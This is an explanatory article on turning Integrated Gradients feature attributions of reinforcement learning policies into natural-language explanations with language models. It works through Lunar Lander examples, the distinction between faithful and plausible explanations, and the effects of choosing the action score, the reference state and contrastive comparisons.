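# Natural-language explanation of reinforcement learning policies from feature attributions

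## What does it mean to explain a learned policy in words?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and reward how to act in an environment. Training produces a policy, which is a function from what the agent observes to what it does. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) lists successes in games, robotics, communication networks and finance. The policies behind these successes are typically deep neural networks, and people cannot see from such a network why it produces one action rather than another. A natural-language explanation is an attempt to give the reason in ordinary sentences, for an engineer looking for a fault or for someone who has to work next to the machine.

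One recent approach has two stages. First, an attribution method such as Integrated Gradients computes an attribution for each input, which is a signed number for how much that input contributed to the policy's output, compared with some reference input. Then a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a very large body of writing to generate text, turns these numbers into sentences. Because the LLM is separate from the policy, whatever it writes about the policy has to come from the numbers it receives or from assumptions about similar tasks from its training.

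### Learning to act from reward

Time runs in steps. At each step the agent receives a state, which is a list of input values, and takes an action. The environment then returns a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard formal version, the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s, a), and a transition function that assigns a probability to each possible next state. A deterministic policy maps each state to one action, π(s) = a. A stochastic policy maps each state to probabilities over the actions, π(a|s). (Where the agent sees only part of its situation, the literature speaks of an observation instead of a state. The difference rarely matters here, and "state" will do for both.)

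*Lunar Lander*, from the public library of practice environments Gymnasium, is simple enough to keep in mind as a whole. A spacecraft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and must land on a pad. The state has eight features: horizontal and vertical position, with the pad at (0, 0); horizontal and vertical velocity; angle; angular velocity; and two yes-or-no values for whether each leg touches the ground. The four actions are doing nothing and firing the left orientation engine, the main engine, or the right orientation engine.

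The rewards define a good landing. The agent gains points for getting closer to the pad and slowing down, and loses points for tilting. It gains 10 points for each leg on the ground, and loses 0.3 points for each frame it fires the main engine and 0.03 for each frame it fires a side engine. It loses 100 points for a crash and gains 100 for a safe landing. An episode counts as a solution if it scores at least 200 points.

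Training aims at a large total over time, so an action that costs points now can still be the right one. The usual formula shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes the return

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, the 100 points for a safe landing 200 steps away count for about 13 points today. Firing the main engine costs 0.3 at once, and whether that is worth paying depends on everything that follows. Two value functions keep the account. The state-value V(s) is the return to expect from state s under a given policy. The action-value Q(s, a) is the return to expect if the agent takes action a in s and follows the policy from then on. The first is the average of the second over the policy's own choices:

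V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s, a)

Two common training algorithms use networks differently, which changes what an attribution measures. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q, the predicted return, for every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. On Lunar Lander, the network has four such outputs. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a network that outputs the probabilities of the actions directly. The falling speed's contribution to the output "fire main engine" is therefore measured in points of expected reward for a DQN, while for PPO it concerns how likely the action is.

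It is hard to explain a policy by reading its network's weights, even when the network is small. A network for this task with two hidden layers of 64 units each is tiny by current standards, with 4,996 weights and biases. Anyone can print them out and follow every multiplication from the eight inputs to the four outputs. But no single weight stands for "brake when falling fast"; if the policy has such a habit, it lies in how thousands of numbers combine. For a DQN, one can also say that the agent fired the engine because that action had the highest Q-value. *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) gives almost exactly that sentence as one possible explanation of such an agent. The sentence is true, but a person wondering about the falling lander learns nothing from it.

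*TREX* (2026), a paper on agents with several objectives, describes the usual division between intrinsic and post-hoc explanations. An intrinsic explanation comes from a policy that people can read by design, such as a decision tree, so no opaque network is needed. A post-hoc explanation comes from applying a separate method to a finished policy. Attributions are post-hoc, so they leave the network unchanged and preserve whatever performance led people to choose it.

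### One decision or the whole policy

An explanation of a learned policy can be local or global. A local explanation covers one action in one state, such as why a landing craft fired its left engine at a particular moment. A global explanation describes the policy as a whole, for example that the craft drops quickly and brakes late. Saulières, who reviewed more than 250 papers, adds an intermediate type that explains a particular sequence of steps, and reports that researchers in the field have not agreed on a single classification.

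Attributions are local. Running Integrated Gradients on step 140 of a landing yields eight numbers for that step, and the numbers may be quite different a second later. Averaging them over many states gives a broader description of the policy, but it can hide a feature that matters a lot in a few states and not at all elsewhere (leg contact is a likely example). In *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, Admoni (2026) instead has an LLM summarize an agent's recorded experience, across many episodes, into an account of its strategy and typical failures. She argues that saliency maps, which highlight influential inputs, and other fragmentary evidence leave too much of the interpretation to the user. She also reports that more abstract and fluent summaries are harder to check against the agent's behaviour.

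### Two early approaches

Explaining policies in words is older than LLMs. In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) observed that people who work with robots may get no useful insight from inspecting the control code, particularly when statistical methods produced its decisions. Their system built descriptions from logged behaviour and put them into sentence templates, so that a robot could answer both general and targeted questions about what it does. On Lunar Lander, such a template might read "I fire the main engine when …", with the conditions filled in from the log. They applied the system to controllers built from hand-written rules, tabular reinforcement learning and deep reinforcement learning, and presented it as a way to help non-experts diagnose faults. The sentences are stiff, but each is based on logged behaviour.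 The log shows the circumstances in which an action occurs, which are not quite the same as the inputs that made the network produce it.

Ehsan and colleagues used human commentary instead. They had 12 people play the arcade game *Frogger* while thinking aloud, wrote a grammar that reproduced the kinds of things the players said, and trained a neural translation model to turn a game state and a move into a sentence. They called this rationalization, an explanation "as if a human had performed the behavior", and said that it need not reflect how the agent decides. When 53 adults watched three robots behave identically, they ranked the one with humanlike commentary highest, the one that only announced its moves second, and the one that displayed only its utility values last. A follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019), used over 2,000 explained moves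 from 60 players. In its first rating study, 128 participants preferred the generated rationales to randomly chosen ones on every measure, including whether the rationale helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did. But the moves in the videos came from human players, so people found the model's reasons good even though the agent's policy had not chosen the moves.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

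An explanation can be convincing without being correct, so that last result need not be awkward. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper on language-processing models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) ask researchers to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. A separate property, usefulness, is whether having the explanation helps people do better at some task.

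Their example is an invented system that explains a text model by highlighting words. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, because an implausible explanation is a sign of a wrong answer. The punctuation highlights are therefore useful even though they are implausible, and none of the highlights are faithful, because the system picked them at random.

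A satisfaction survey therefore cannot establish faithfulness, and neither can a test in which users perform better. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement of explanations at all, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also think a yes-or-no standard is unachievable, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something, and they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness on particular tasks and inputs. Nobody has settled how to measure those degrees. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely on this subject, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because researchers can only test it through proxies that rest on different assumptions and may measure different things.

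The distinction between faithful and plausible explanations matters more with LLMs because they are good at writing fluently. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that current LLMs tend to favor plausible explanations, and suggests that training on human preferences may work against faithful ones. That argument is about LLMs explaining their own answers. It is unclear how far it applies to an LLM explaining a lander's policy, a task closer to reporting a table of numbers. The LLM might do better there because it has something definite to report, or worse because it has no access to the policy beyond the information it is given.

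### From policy to reader

The policy receives a state and produces an action, and an attribution method assigns a number to each feature of the state. A researcher or a script then puts the feature names, values and attributions into a prompt for an LLM, which writes an explanation for a person to read. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses this approach to answer questions about which features matter. It computes attributions with DeepSHAP, a different method from Integrated Gradients, and passes them to LLM components that write the answer.

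Suppose the lander is close to the ground and falling fast, and the policy fires the main engine. The attributions for that action, invented for this example, are +1.8 for vertical velocity, +0.5 for height, −0.3 for angle, and almost nothing for the rest. The LLM writes that the craft braked because it was falling fast near the ground. This explanation could be wrong in several ways, even though a reader would probably accept it.

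The attributions may misdescribe the policy. For example, a method can assign 1.8 to vertical velocity even though the action actually depended on height and would have been the same if the fall had been slower. An LLM that described these attributions accurately would repeat the error, and a more careful prompt would not fix it. Detecting the error requires changing the policy's inputs and observing whether its action changes.

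The LLM can also misreport attributions that are correct. It could drop the minus sign and write that the tilt, too, was a reason to fire. It could misread the units. Gymnasium warns that the state's units are inconsistent, and with its conversion factors a reading of 0.5 means 5 length units sideways but only about 3.3 units of height. The LLM could also add a plausible reason that the attributions don't support, such as that the lander held back earlier to save its remaining fuel. Fuel in this environment is infinite, and none of the eight features measures it. Somebody who knows the game might still miss the error, because training deducts points for firing and so gives the policy a reason to fire sparingly. The way to check for such errors is to compare the text with the prompt.

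A reader can also draw a wrong conclusion from an accurate explanation. Someone who reads "it braked because it was falling fast near the ground" may infer that the agent brakes whenever it falls fast. This generalizes from a single state to the whole policy, which may act differently at greater height or at a steep angle. Simulatability tests, in which someone uses an explanation to predict the agent's actions in other states, check for this kind of mistake. Expertise may offer little protection against a related one. Jacovi and Goldberg cite work by Kaur and colleagues (2019) in which even experts trusted explanations to be faithful without any guarantee that they were.

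These errors can also cancel out, which makes them hard to detect from the finished text alone. Suppose the attributions wrongly rank the angle first, but the LLM ignores them and gives the textbook reason, falling speed, which happens to be correct for this policy. The explanation is then true even though both steps that produced it failed. If a badly trained policy instead fires its engine because of some odd pattern it learned, the same LLM may well write the same explanation, which would then be false.

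## How does Integrated Gradients divide a policy's output among its inputs?

Integrated Gradients (IG) starts from the action score, a single number taken from the policy's output, and divides it into one signed share for each feature of the state. A Lunar Lander policy is too large to work through by hand, but a much smaller invented one is enough to show the method. It has two features, descent speed s and height h, and its preference for firing the main engine over doing nothing is

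F(s, h) = max(0, 2s − h)

The policy's score for the engine increases with the craft's falling speed s and decreases with its height h, but never drops below zero. At s = 1.5 and h = 1, the score is 3 − 1 = 2. Integrated Gradients has to divide that 2 between speed and height.

### The slope at a single point

A natural starting point is the gradient, a list of slopes that measure how fast the score changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Training a neural network requires gradients, so every deep learning library can compute them. In this state, the slope is 2 for speed and −1 for height. Multiplying each slope by its feature's value gives +3 for speed and −1 for height, which sum to the score of 2. This method would be good enough for a function this close to a straight line.

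If the preference is capped at 1, the score becomes min(1, max(0, 2s − h)). In the same state, 2s − h is still 2, so the score is 1 and both slopes are zero. The slopes are correct for small changes, since a slightly faster or slower fall wouldn't change the score. But they don't explain why the score is 1 and not 0, because they give neither feature any credit.

This flattening is called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced IG, illustrates it with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z) is one of the most common building blocks of neural networks. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat beyond that, so its gradient at x = 2 is zero. The cap on the lander's score is the same function.

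Policies that output probabilities routinely saturate. If an action has probability p, the slope of p with respect to the network's raw output for that action is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The gradient therefore shrinks as the policy becomes more certain, and people may well want explanations of those confident decisions. Plain gradients are still used, however. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), on industrial compressed air, averages the absolute gradient over many states and also computes SHAP values. States in which the output is saturated add almost nothing to such an average.

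### Averaging the slopes along a path

IG gets around the flat region by measuring the slopes all the way from a reference state to the actual state. (The technical literature calls the reference state the baseline.) For the small lander, let the reference be (0, 0), a craft at rest on the ground, where the score is 0. Other references are possible and give other results. The attribution of feature i is

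IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here x is the actual state, x′ is the reference state, and F is the action score. As α goes from 0 to 1, the blend x′ + α(x − x′) moves from the reference state to the actual state. At α = 0.5, every feature is halfway between its two values. The fraction with the ∂ signs is the slope of the score for feature i at that blend. Because α covers a distance of 1, integrating these slopes over the path gives their average. IG multiplies this average slope by the feature's actual value minus its reference value.

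For the uncapped lander, every blend has s = 1.5α and h = α, so 2s − h = 2α, which is positive everywhere after the start. The slopes are 2 and −1 all along the path. IG assigns 1.5 × 2 = +3 to speed and 1 × (−1) = −1 to height, the same as before.

With the cap, the score rises until α = 0.5, where 2α reaches 1, and then stays flat. The slopes are 2 and −1 on the first half of the path and zero on the second half, so their averages are 1 and −0.5. The attributions are +1.5 for speed and −0.5 for height, which sum to the capped score of 1. All the credit comes from the part of the path where the score was still rising. In a trained network, the flat part is rarely perfectly flat, and any slope there also affects the average. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) tests experimentally whether the steep part contributes most of the attribution.

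IG doesn't fix every case of saturation. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) points out that if the whole path lies in a flat region, every slope on it is zero and so is every attribution. This happens with the lander at s = 0.4 and h = 1, where 2s − h is −0.2. The quantity is negative all the way from the reference, so the score stays at zero and IG attributes 0 to both speed and height. An attribution of 0 doesn't mean that height is irrelevant here. The height keeps the engine off, since the score would be 0.8 at the same speed and zero height.

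### Three properties, and how far they go

Attribution methods are hard to test directly because a strange result could come from either the network's behavior or a flaw in the method. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore listed properties that any such method should have, and designed IG to have them.

*Sensitivity* has two parts. If the actual state and the reference differ in only one feature and their scores differ, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. If the score does not depend on a feature, that feature must get zero attribution. The plain gradient violates the first part for the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

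*Implementation invariance* means that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same attributions, even if their internals differ. Two training runs can produce different weights that compute the same function, and it would be odd if the explanations differed. IG has this property because it uses only the gradients of the function as a whole. Sundararajan and colleagues show that two earlier methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, lack it.

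*Completeness* means that the attributions sum to the difference in score between the actual state and the reference:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The argument is short. Write g(α) for the score at the blend with weight α. As α increases, every feature moves at once, each at a speed of xᵢ − x′ᵢ. By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum of the features' separate effects:

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

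Integrating both sides from α = 0 to α = 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x′) on the left and the sum of the attributions on the right. Completeness also implies the first part of sensitivity, because if the input and baseline differ in only one feature, that feature's attribution must equal the whole difference in output.

Completeness also gives the attributions the same unit as the score. A negative attribution means that the feature, compared with its reference value, lowered the score.

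But many other divisions are also complete. Suppose that the path from (0, 0) changed the height first and then the speed. In the uncapped lander, a craft with zero speed has a score of zero at every height, so height would get 0 from the first leg and speed would get the whole 2 from the second. This division into +2 and 0 has the same total as +3 and −1. Shapley values, which average over all such orders, give yet another division. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the simplest path and because it gives identical attributions to two features that play identical roles. They claimed that IG was the only path method that does this. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They prove repaired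 versions under other conditions, including that changing a feature's units doesn't change its attribution. IG meets this condition because if a feature's values become ten times larger, its slope becomes ten times smaller, and the product stays the same. This is useful for Lunar Lander, whose features have inconsistent units.

IG can also be undefined. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example F = max(x₁, x₂) with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The two features are equal all along the straight path, and the maximum has a kink, with no defined slopes, wherever they are equal. Lunar Lander's two leg-contact features move together like this if both legs are off the ground in the reference and on it in the actual state. A trained network probably won't have a kink exactly there. If it did, the software would still return a number, but that number would depend on how the maximum was coded.

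### Computing it

A computer cannot usually solve the integral exactly, so it takes the slopes at a limited number of points. The procedure is:

1. Choose the action score F and the reference state x′.
2. Choose a number of steps m and construct the m blends x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k = 1 to m.
3. Compute the gradient of the score at each blend.
4. For each feature, average the m slopes.
5. Multiply each average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
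6. Add up the attributions and compare the sum with F(x) − F(x′). If the gap is too large, increase m and repeat.

With m = 5, the capped lander gives these values:

| α | Speed | Height | Score | Slope for speed | Slope for height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | −1 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | −1 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

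The average slopes are 0.8 and −0.4, so the attributions are +1.2 and −0.4. They sum to 0.8, but the score rose by 1. The gap of 0.2 is due to the coarse steps. The slopes are nonzero on half of the path, but only two of the five points fall in that half. With 25 steps, the gap shrinks to 0.04.

*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this gap equals the error in numerically integrating the total score along the path. The gap is therefore a good check on the total, but not on the individual attributions. Compared with the exact values, the table's attribution for speed is 0.3 too low and its attribution for height is 0.1 too high. These errors partly cancel, so the gap of 0.2 understates the error for speed. For other functions, the errors can cancel completely. It is safer to double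 m and see whether the individual attributions change.

The number of steps needed depends on the network. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 usually bring the sum to within 5 percent, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. For a related calculation on image networks, *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports a gap that starts below 1 percent and is negligible at 64 steps. *XU-RS* (2026), on a language model, used 512 points for 123 of its references and 2,048 for the remaining five. A policy with eight inputs and two small layers takes so little compute to evaluate that there is little reason to limit the number of steps.

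Better placement of the points can also reduce the error. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate upper limit for the error and places the points to keep it small. This limit grows with how quickly the gradient changes and with the square of the distance between neighbouring points. The derivation assumes that gradients change smoothly, but the capped lander's gradient jumps. Feng and colleagues instead build the network entirely from polynomials, for which a classical integration rule is exact, so a network of four blocks needs only eight evaluations. This doesn't help explain a ReLU policy that has already been trained.

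The software library Captum already implements IG. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Explainability*, an undated online demonstration, uses it to run IG on a Lunar Lander agent and lets the visitor choose between an all-zero reference and a running average. Checking the sum is still normal practice. For example, *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which replaces the straight line with a different path, reports the gap for individual samples.

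A small gap shows that the integral was approximated accurately, but not that the reference was sensible or that the network behaves sensibly at the blends. Some blends are impossible states, such as one where a leg half touches the ground.

### A cloud controller and a walking robot

*Towards understanding of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents used in Cloud Resource Management* (Małota, Koperek and Funika, 2023) presents an early tool of this kind for a control policy. The agent rents virtual machines, which are slices of a data centre's computers, to process a stream of computing jobs. The state has seven features: the share of machines allocated, the average and 90th percentile of both processor and memory use, and overall and recent measures of how long jobs are waiting. The agent can add or remove a small, medium or large machine or do nothing, for a total of seven actions. The reward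 is the negative of the total cost, which is 20 cents per machine-hour plus a small penalty for each second of delay. All training took place in simulation.

Małota and colleagues trained DQN and PPO agents with several kinds of network and applied IG to the action that each agent chose. In one case, a DQN agent removed a large machine while processor use was high, jobs were waiting a long time and few machines were running. A human operator would have added machines or done nothing. The two processor features had the largest attributions in favour of removal. This helps an engineer narrow the search to what the agent learned about processor load. The attributions don't show why the agent learned it, though, and an engineer could see that the decision was wrong without them. A PPO agent removed a large machine in a more suitable situation, when most machines were allocated and the queue was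 almost empty. In that case, the share of machines allocated had the main positive attribution.

To describe whole policies, they averaged the absolute attributions over hundreds of decisions. Agents trained for the same job had quite different profiles. A DQN agent with a plain network relied mainly on three features: the two processor figures and the share of machines allocated. A PPO agent with a memory relied mainly on the share of machines allocated, while a PPO agent whose convolutional network receives the last 15 time steps spread its attributions over five features. Because absolute values discard the signs, these averages cannot show whether high processor use counts for or against removing a machine, which is what the faulty decision got wrong.

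Małota and colleagues also tracked the attributions of a DQN agent with a convolutional network during training. The attributions were initially scattered over many features and time steps, but by the end they were concentrated on three features and the three most recent steps. Małota and colleagues suggest that a smaller input would be enough. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has since developed a systematic method for tracking reliance on features during training, across several algorithms and environments.

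Finally, they removed the recent waiting time, which had a negligible attribution in one agent, and retrained that agent. It performed about as well as before. This supports IG as a way to find inputs that an agent can do without. It is weaker evidence about the original policy, because retraining produces a new policy, which could get much the same information from the overall waiting time. The paper also doesn't report the completeness gap or the reference state, so readers can't tell what the attributions compare the decisions with.

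Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran a more thorough retraining test in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to recover its balance, trot and bound, using 64 input values from nine types of signal. IG assigned about 80 percent of the total importance to four types: joint positions, the direction of gravity, and the body's linear and angular velocity. Policies trained on those four alone did about as well as policies trained on all nine. Leaving out key signals significantly reduced performance or the rate of successful learning. The most important signal also changed within a single movement, from the direction of gravity while the robot was flipping itself over to the joint positions once it was standing.

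Yu and colleagues describe these values as the amount by which the actions change when a signal varies, which is closer to a description of the plain gradient. In the capped lander, speed has an attribution of +1.5, yet the score does not change when the speed varies a little. IG compares the state with a reference, and an explanation that leaves out the reference can lead readers to confuse attributions with gradients.

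### No goal, no plan, no rule

The IG formula uses only the action score and two states, not the reward function. An attribution of +3 for descent speed is therefore equally consistent with a policy that brakes because crashes were penalized in training and a policy that picked up a speed-related habit by accident. Even for a DQN, whose score is an amount of expected reward, IG divides that amount among the inputs rather than among the things that earn reward, such as a soft landing or saved fuel.

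The attributions describe one output at one moment, not a plan. A sentence like "it is braking now so that it can drift to the pad later" needs evidence about later steps, and a network that maps each state directly to an action may not represent any later steps.

Attributions don't give a rule for calculating the score in other states either. In the earlier example, the capped lander has a score of 1, with +1.5 attributed to speed. At half the speed (s = 0.75, h = 1), the score is 0.5, but halving the speed attribution would predict 0.25. At zero speed, the score is 0, but subtracting the whole attribution would predict −0.5. To find the score in another state, one has to run the policy on that state.

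Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features or the logic of the network. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) similarly distinguish attribution from how the output would change if somebody altered a feature, and call confusing the two a major source of misinterpretation. Different policies can also have identical attributions. If the max is removed from the uncapped lander, the score becomes 2s − h, but IG from the reference (0, 0) still gives +3 and −1. An LLM that receives only the original state, its score and the two attributions therefore gets the same prompt for both policies. Yet for a craft hovering at height 1, the first policy has a score of 0, no preference either way, while the second has −1, a clear preference for leaving the engine off.

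## How do the action score, the reference state and the time span change the result?

In the small lander example, Integrated Gradients gave falling speed an attribution of +3 and height −1. Those numbers hold for one action score (the preference for firing over doing nothing), one reference state (a craft at rest on the ground) and one moment. Someone has to choose all three before running the software. Different choices can change the attributions' size, order and even signs, although the policy stays the same.

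### Logits and probabilities

A policy that picks from a list of actions usually computes a raw number for each action, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor. Suppose the lander's network gives doing nothing a logit of 4h and firing a logit of max(0, 2s − h) + 4h. The term 4h appears in both, so it cannot affect the choice. If IG divides up the firing logit alone, from the same reference as before, speed gets +3 and height gets −1 + 4 = +3, even though height counted against firing. An LLM given those two numbers would probably write that the craft fired because it was falling fast and because it was high up.

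Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out what happens to the slopes. Their formula for the probability of action i can be written as

∂pᵢ/∂x = pᵢ × (∂zᵢ/∂x − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂zⱼ/∂x)

The bracket is the slope of the action's own logit minus the probability-weighted average slope of all the logits. If a feature raises every logit at the same rate K, the bracket is K − K = 0. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude from the same cancellation that individual logits are "meaningless on their own". Two training runs could produce policies with identical probabilities but different logits. IG applied to the logits would then give two different explanations of the same behaviour, despite its implementation invariance, because the logits are different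 functions.

The algebra shows that a shared term can be arbitrarily large, but it doesn't show that the term is usually large. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that, for both gradient and path methods, attributing logits locates the relevant part of an input better than attributing probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret themselves find it puzzling that logit gradients look so orderly in ordinary networks.

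Attributing the probability removes the shared term but changes the weighting. With only two actions, the lander's probability of firing is 1/(1 + exp(−F)), where F is the preference from before. This probability rises from 0.5 at the reference to 0.88 in the actual state. IG divides the rise of 0.38 into about +0.57 for speed and −0.19 for height. The ratio is still 3 to −1 because the slopes of F with respect to speed and height stay in the same proportion along the whole path.

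That is specific to this simple lander. Dividing the probability gives most weight to the parts of the path where the probability is still far from 0 and 1, because it barely changes once it is close to either. In another policy, the preference might rise by 3 on the first half of the path because of speed alone, and by 4 on the second half because of height alone. Dividing the preference gives speed 3 and height 4. Dividing the probability gives speed 0.45 and height 0.05, because the action's probability has already reached 0.95 by the halfway point.

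Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured how much the choice of score matters in a language model. For 120 questions, Nguyen applied IG to the logit, the probability and the log probability of the same output token (a word fragment), then compared how each score ranked the prompt's tokens. The correlations between rankings were 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 means identical, and only about half of the top five tokens matched. These figures may not carry over to a lander, which has four possible outputs rather than tens of thousands, but the cause of the disagreement is the same.

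Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities for path methods such as IG, but suggest log-probabilities as an alternative worth testing. In a single state, the gradients of a probability and its logarithm differ only by a common factor, so they rank the features identically. That factor changes along a path, so the rankings can differ. This is consistent with one of their image examples, where the two scores produced nearly the same map with single-point methods but visibly different maps with a path method.

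### Why this action and not another?

Attributing the difference between two logits removes the shared term without limiting the score to the range from 0 to 1. It also makes the question more specific. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example of a model that continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attributions tend to favour the last word, "from", which rules out most words that don't end in "-ing". Contrastive attributions highlight "dog" when the question is why the model chose "barking" instead of "crying", and "stop" when the alternative is "walking".

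Their method subtracts the gradient of the alternative's output from the gradient of the target's. They tested it on sentence pairs in which a known word determines the correct grammar. For example, "teenagers" requires "themselves" instead of "herself". Contrastive attributions generally matched the known word better than ordinary ones, which did not always beat random numbers. In a separate study with people, contrastive explanations significantly improved predictions of the model's choices. They tested simpler gradient methods and word deletion, not IG.

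If the reference state stays the same, IG's attributions for the difference between two action logits equal the attributions for one logit minus those for the other. In Lunar Lander, running IG once for each of the four actions is therefore enough to compare any pair by subtraction. The attributions can differ a lot between comparisons. For example, a fast fall might raise the logits of the main engine and the left engine equally. Speed would then explain why the craft fired an engine rather than none, and the angle might explain why it fired the left engine rather than the main one. The explanation "it fired the left engine because it was falling fast" omits the alternative action, so readers will supply their own.

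### Expected reward and continuous actions

A DQN's action scores are Q-values, so the term they share measures how good the situation is, whatever the agent does next. This can produce attributions with a surprising sign. Suppose the Q-values are 95 for firing and 100 for doing nothing when the craft is hovering, and 60 and 40 when it is falling fast at the same height. Only the speed has changed, so its attribution is −35 for the Q-value of firing and −60 for that of doing nothing. For the difference between the two, firing minus doing nothing, its attribution is +25. Falling fast makes the situation worse but makes firing the better action, although a reader who saw only the −35 would think the speed counted against firing.

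The reverse may have happened with the cloud controller that removed a machine under heavy load. If the attributed score was the Q-value of removal, the large positive attributions for processor use could have applied to all seven actions, not just removal.

*Explain Your Move* (2019) presents a method that alters one feature at a time and assigns low importance for the chosen action to any feature that shifts all Q-values equally. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) describes earlier methods that measured changes in Q-values, state values or the distribution of actions, so they explain different things. The state value V(s) involves no particular action, so its attributions can only explain why the agent expects a good or bad outcome. In PPO, a separate network often estimates this value, and the attributions then describe that network, not the one that chooses actions.

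Some policies choose an amount, such as a throttle setting, at random from a bell curve. The probability of any exact amount is then generally zero, so *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) divides the mean action, such as the torque a policy is expected to apply to a pendulum, among the input features. For a throttle, a positive attribution means that the feature raises the setting rather than favours firing. A policy with two throttles needs two sets of attributions.

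### Compared with what?

The reference state does not affect the policy's actions, but it can reverse the sign of an attribution. If the small lander's reference moves from (0, 0) to (0, 2), a craft hovering at height 2, the blends have s = 1.5α and h = 2 − α. Then 2s − h = 4α − 2, which is positive only on the second half of the path, so the average slopes are 1 for speed and −0.5 for height. The attributions are 1.5 × 1 = +1.5 for speed and (1 − 2) × (−0.5) = +0.5 for height.

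| Reference (speed, height) | Score there | Speed | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), at rest on the ground | 0 | +3 | −1 |
| (0, 2), hovering at height 2 | 0 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| (1, 1), falling more slowly at the same height | 1 | +1 | 0 |

Every row is correct. Being at height 1 is a reason not to fire compared with a craft on the ground, a reason to fire compared with a craft at height 2, and no reason at all compared with a craft at height 1. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits an IG attribution into the distance from the reference and the accumulated gradients. The gradients, which measure the policy's response to height, are negative in both of the first two rows, so the attribution changes sign because the distance changes from +1 to −1.

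Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference with a score near zero and a complete absence of signal, so that the attributions reflect only the input. For a photograph, a black image seems a natural choice. The advice does little to narrow the choice for a controller, because the first two references in the table both have a score of exactly zero, and a speed of zero is still a measurement rather than an absence of signal. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), a study of weather-like systems, similarly calls a "null" state ambiguous for systems that change over time, and sees an advantage in an explicit reference because it makes the question clear.

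An all-zero input is probably the easiest reference to code. In Lunar Lander, it represents an upright craft at rest at the pad with no leg contact detected, a state that a policy will hardly ever encounter. A zero reference also gives almost no attribution to inputs at or near zero, because their distance from it is almost zero, as *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out. The angle of a perfectly upright lander would therefore get no attribution, even if the policy fires the main engine only when the craft is upright.

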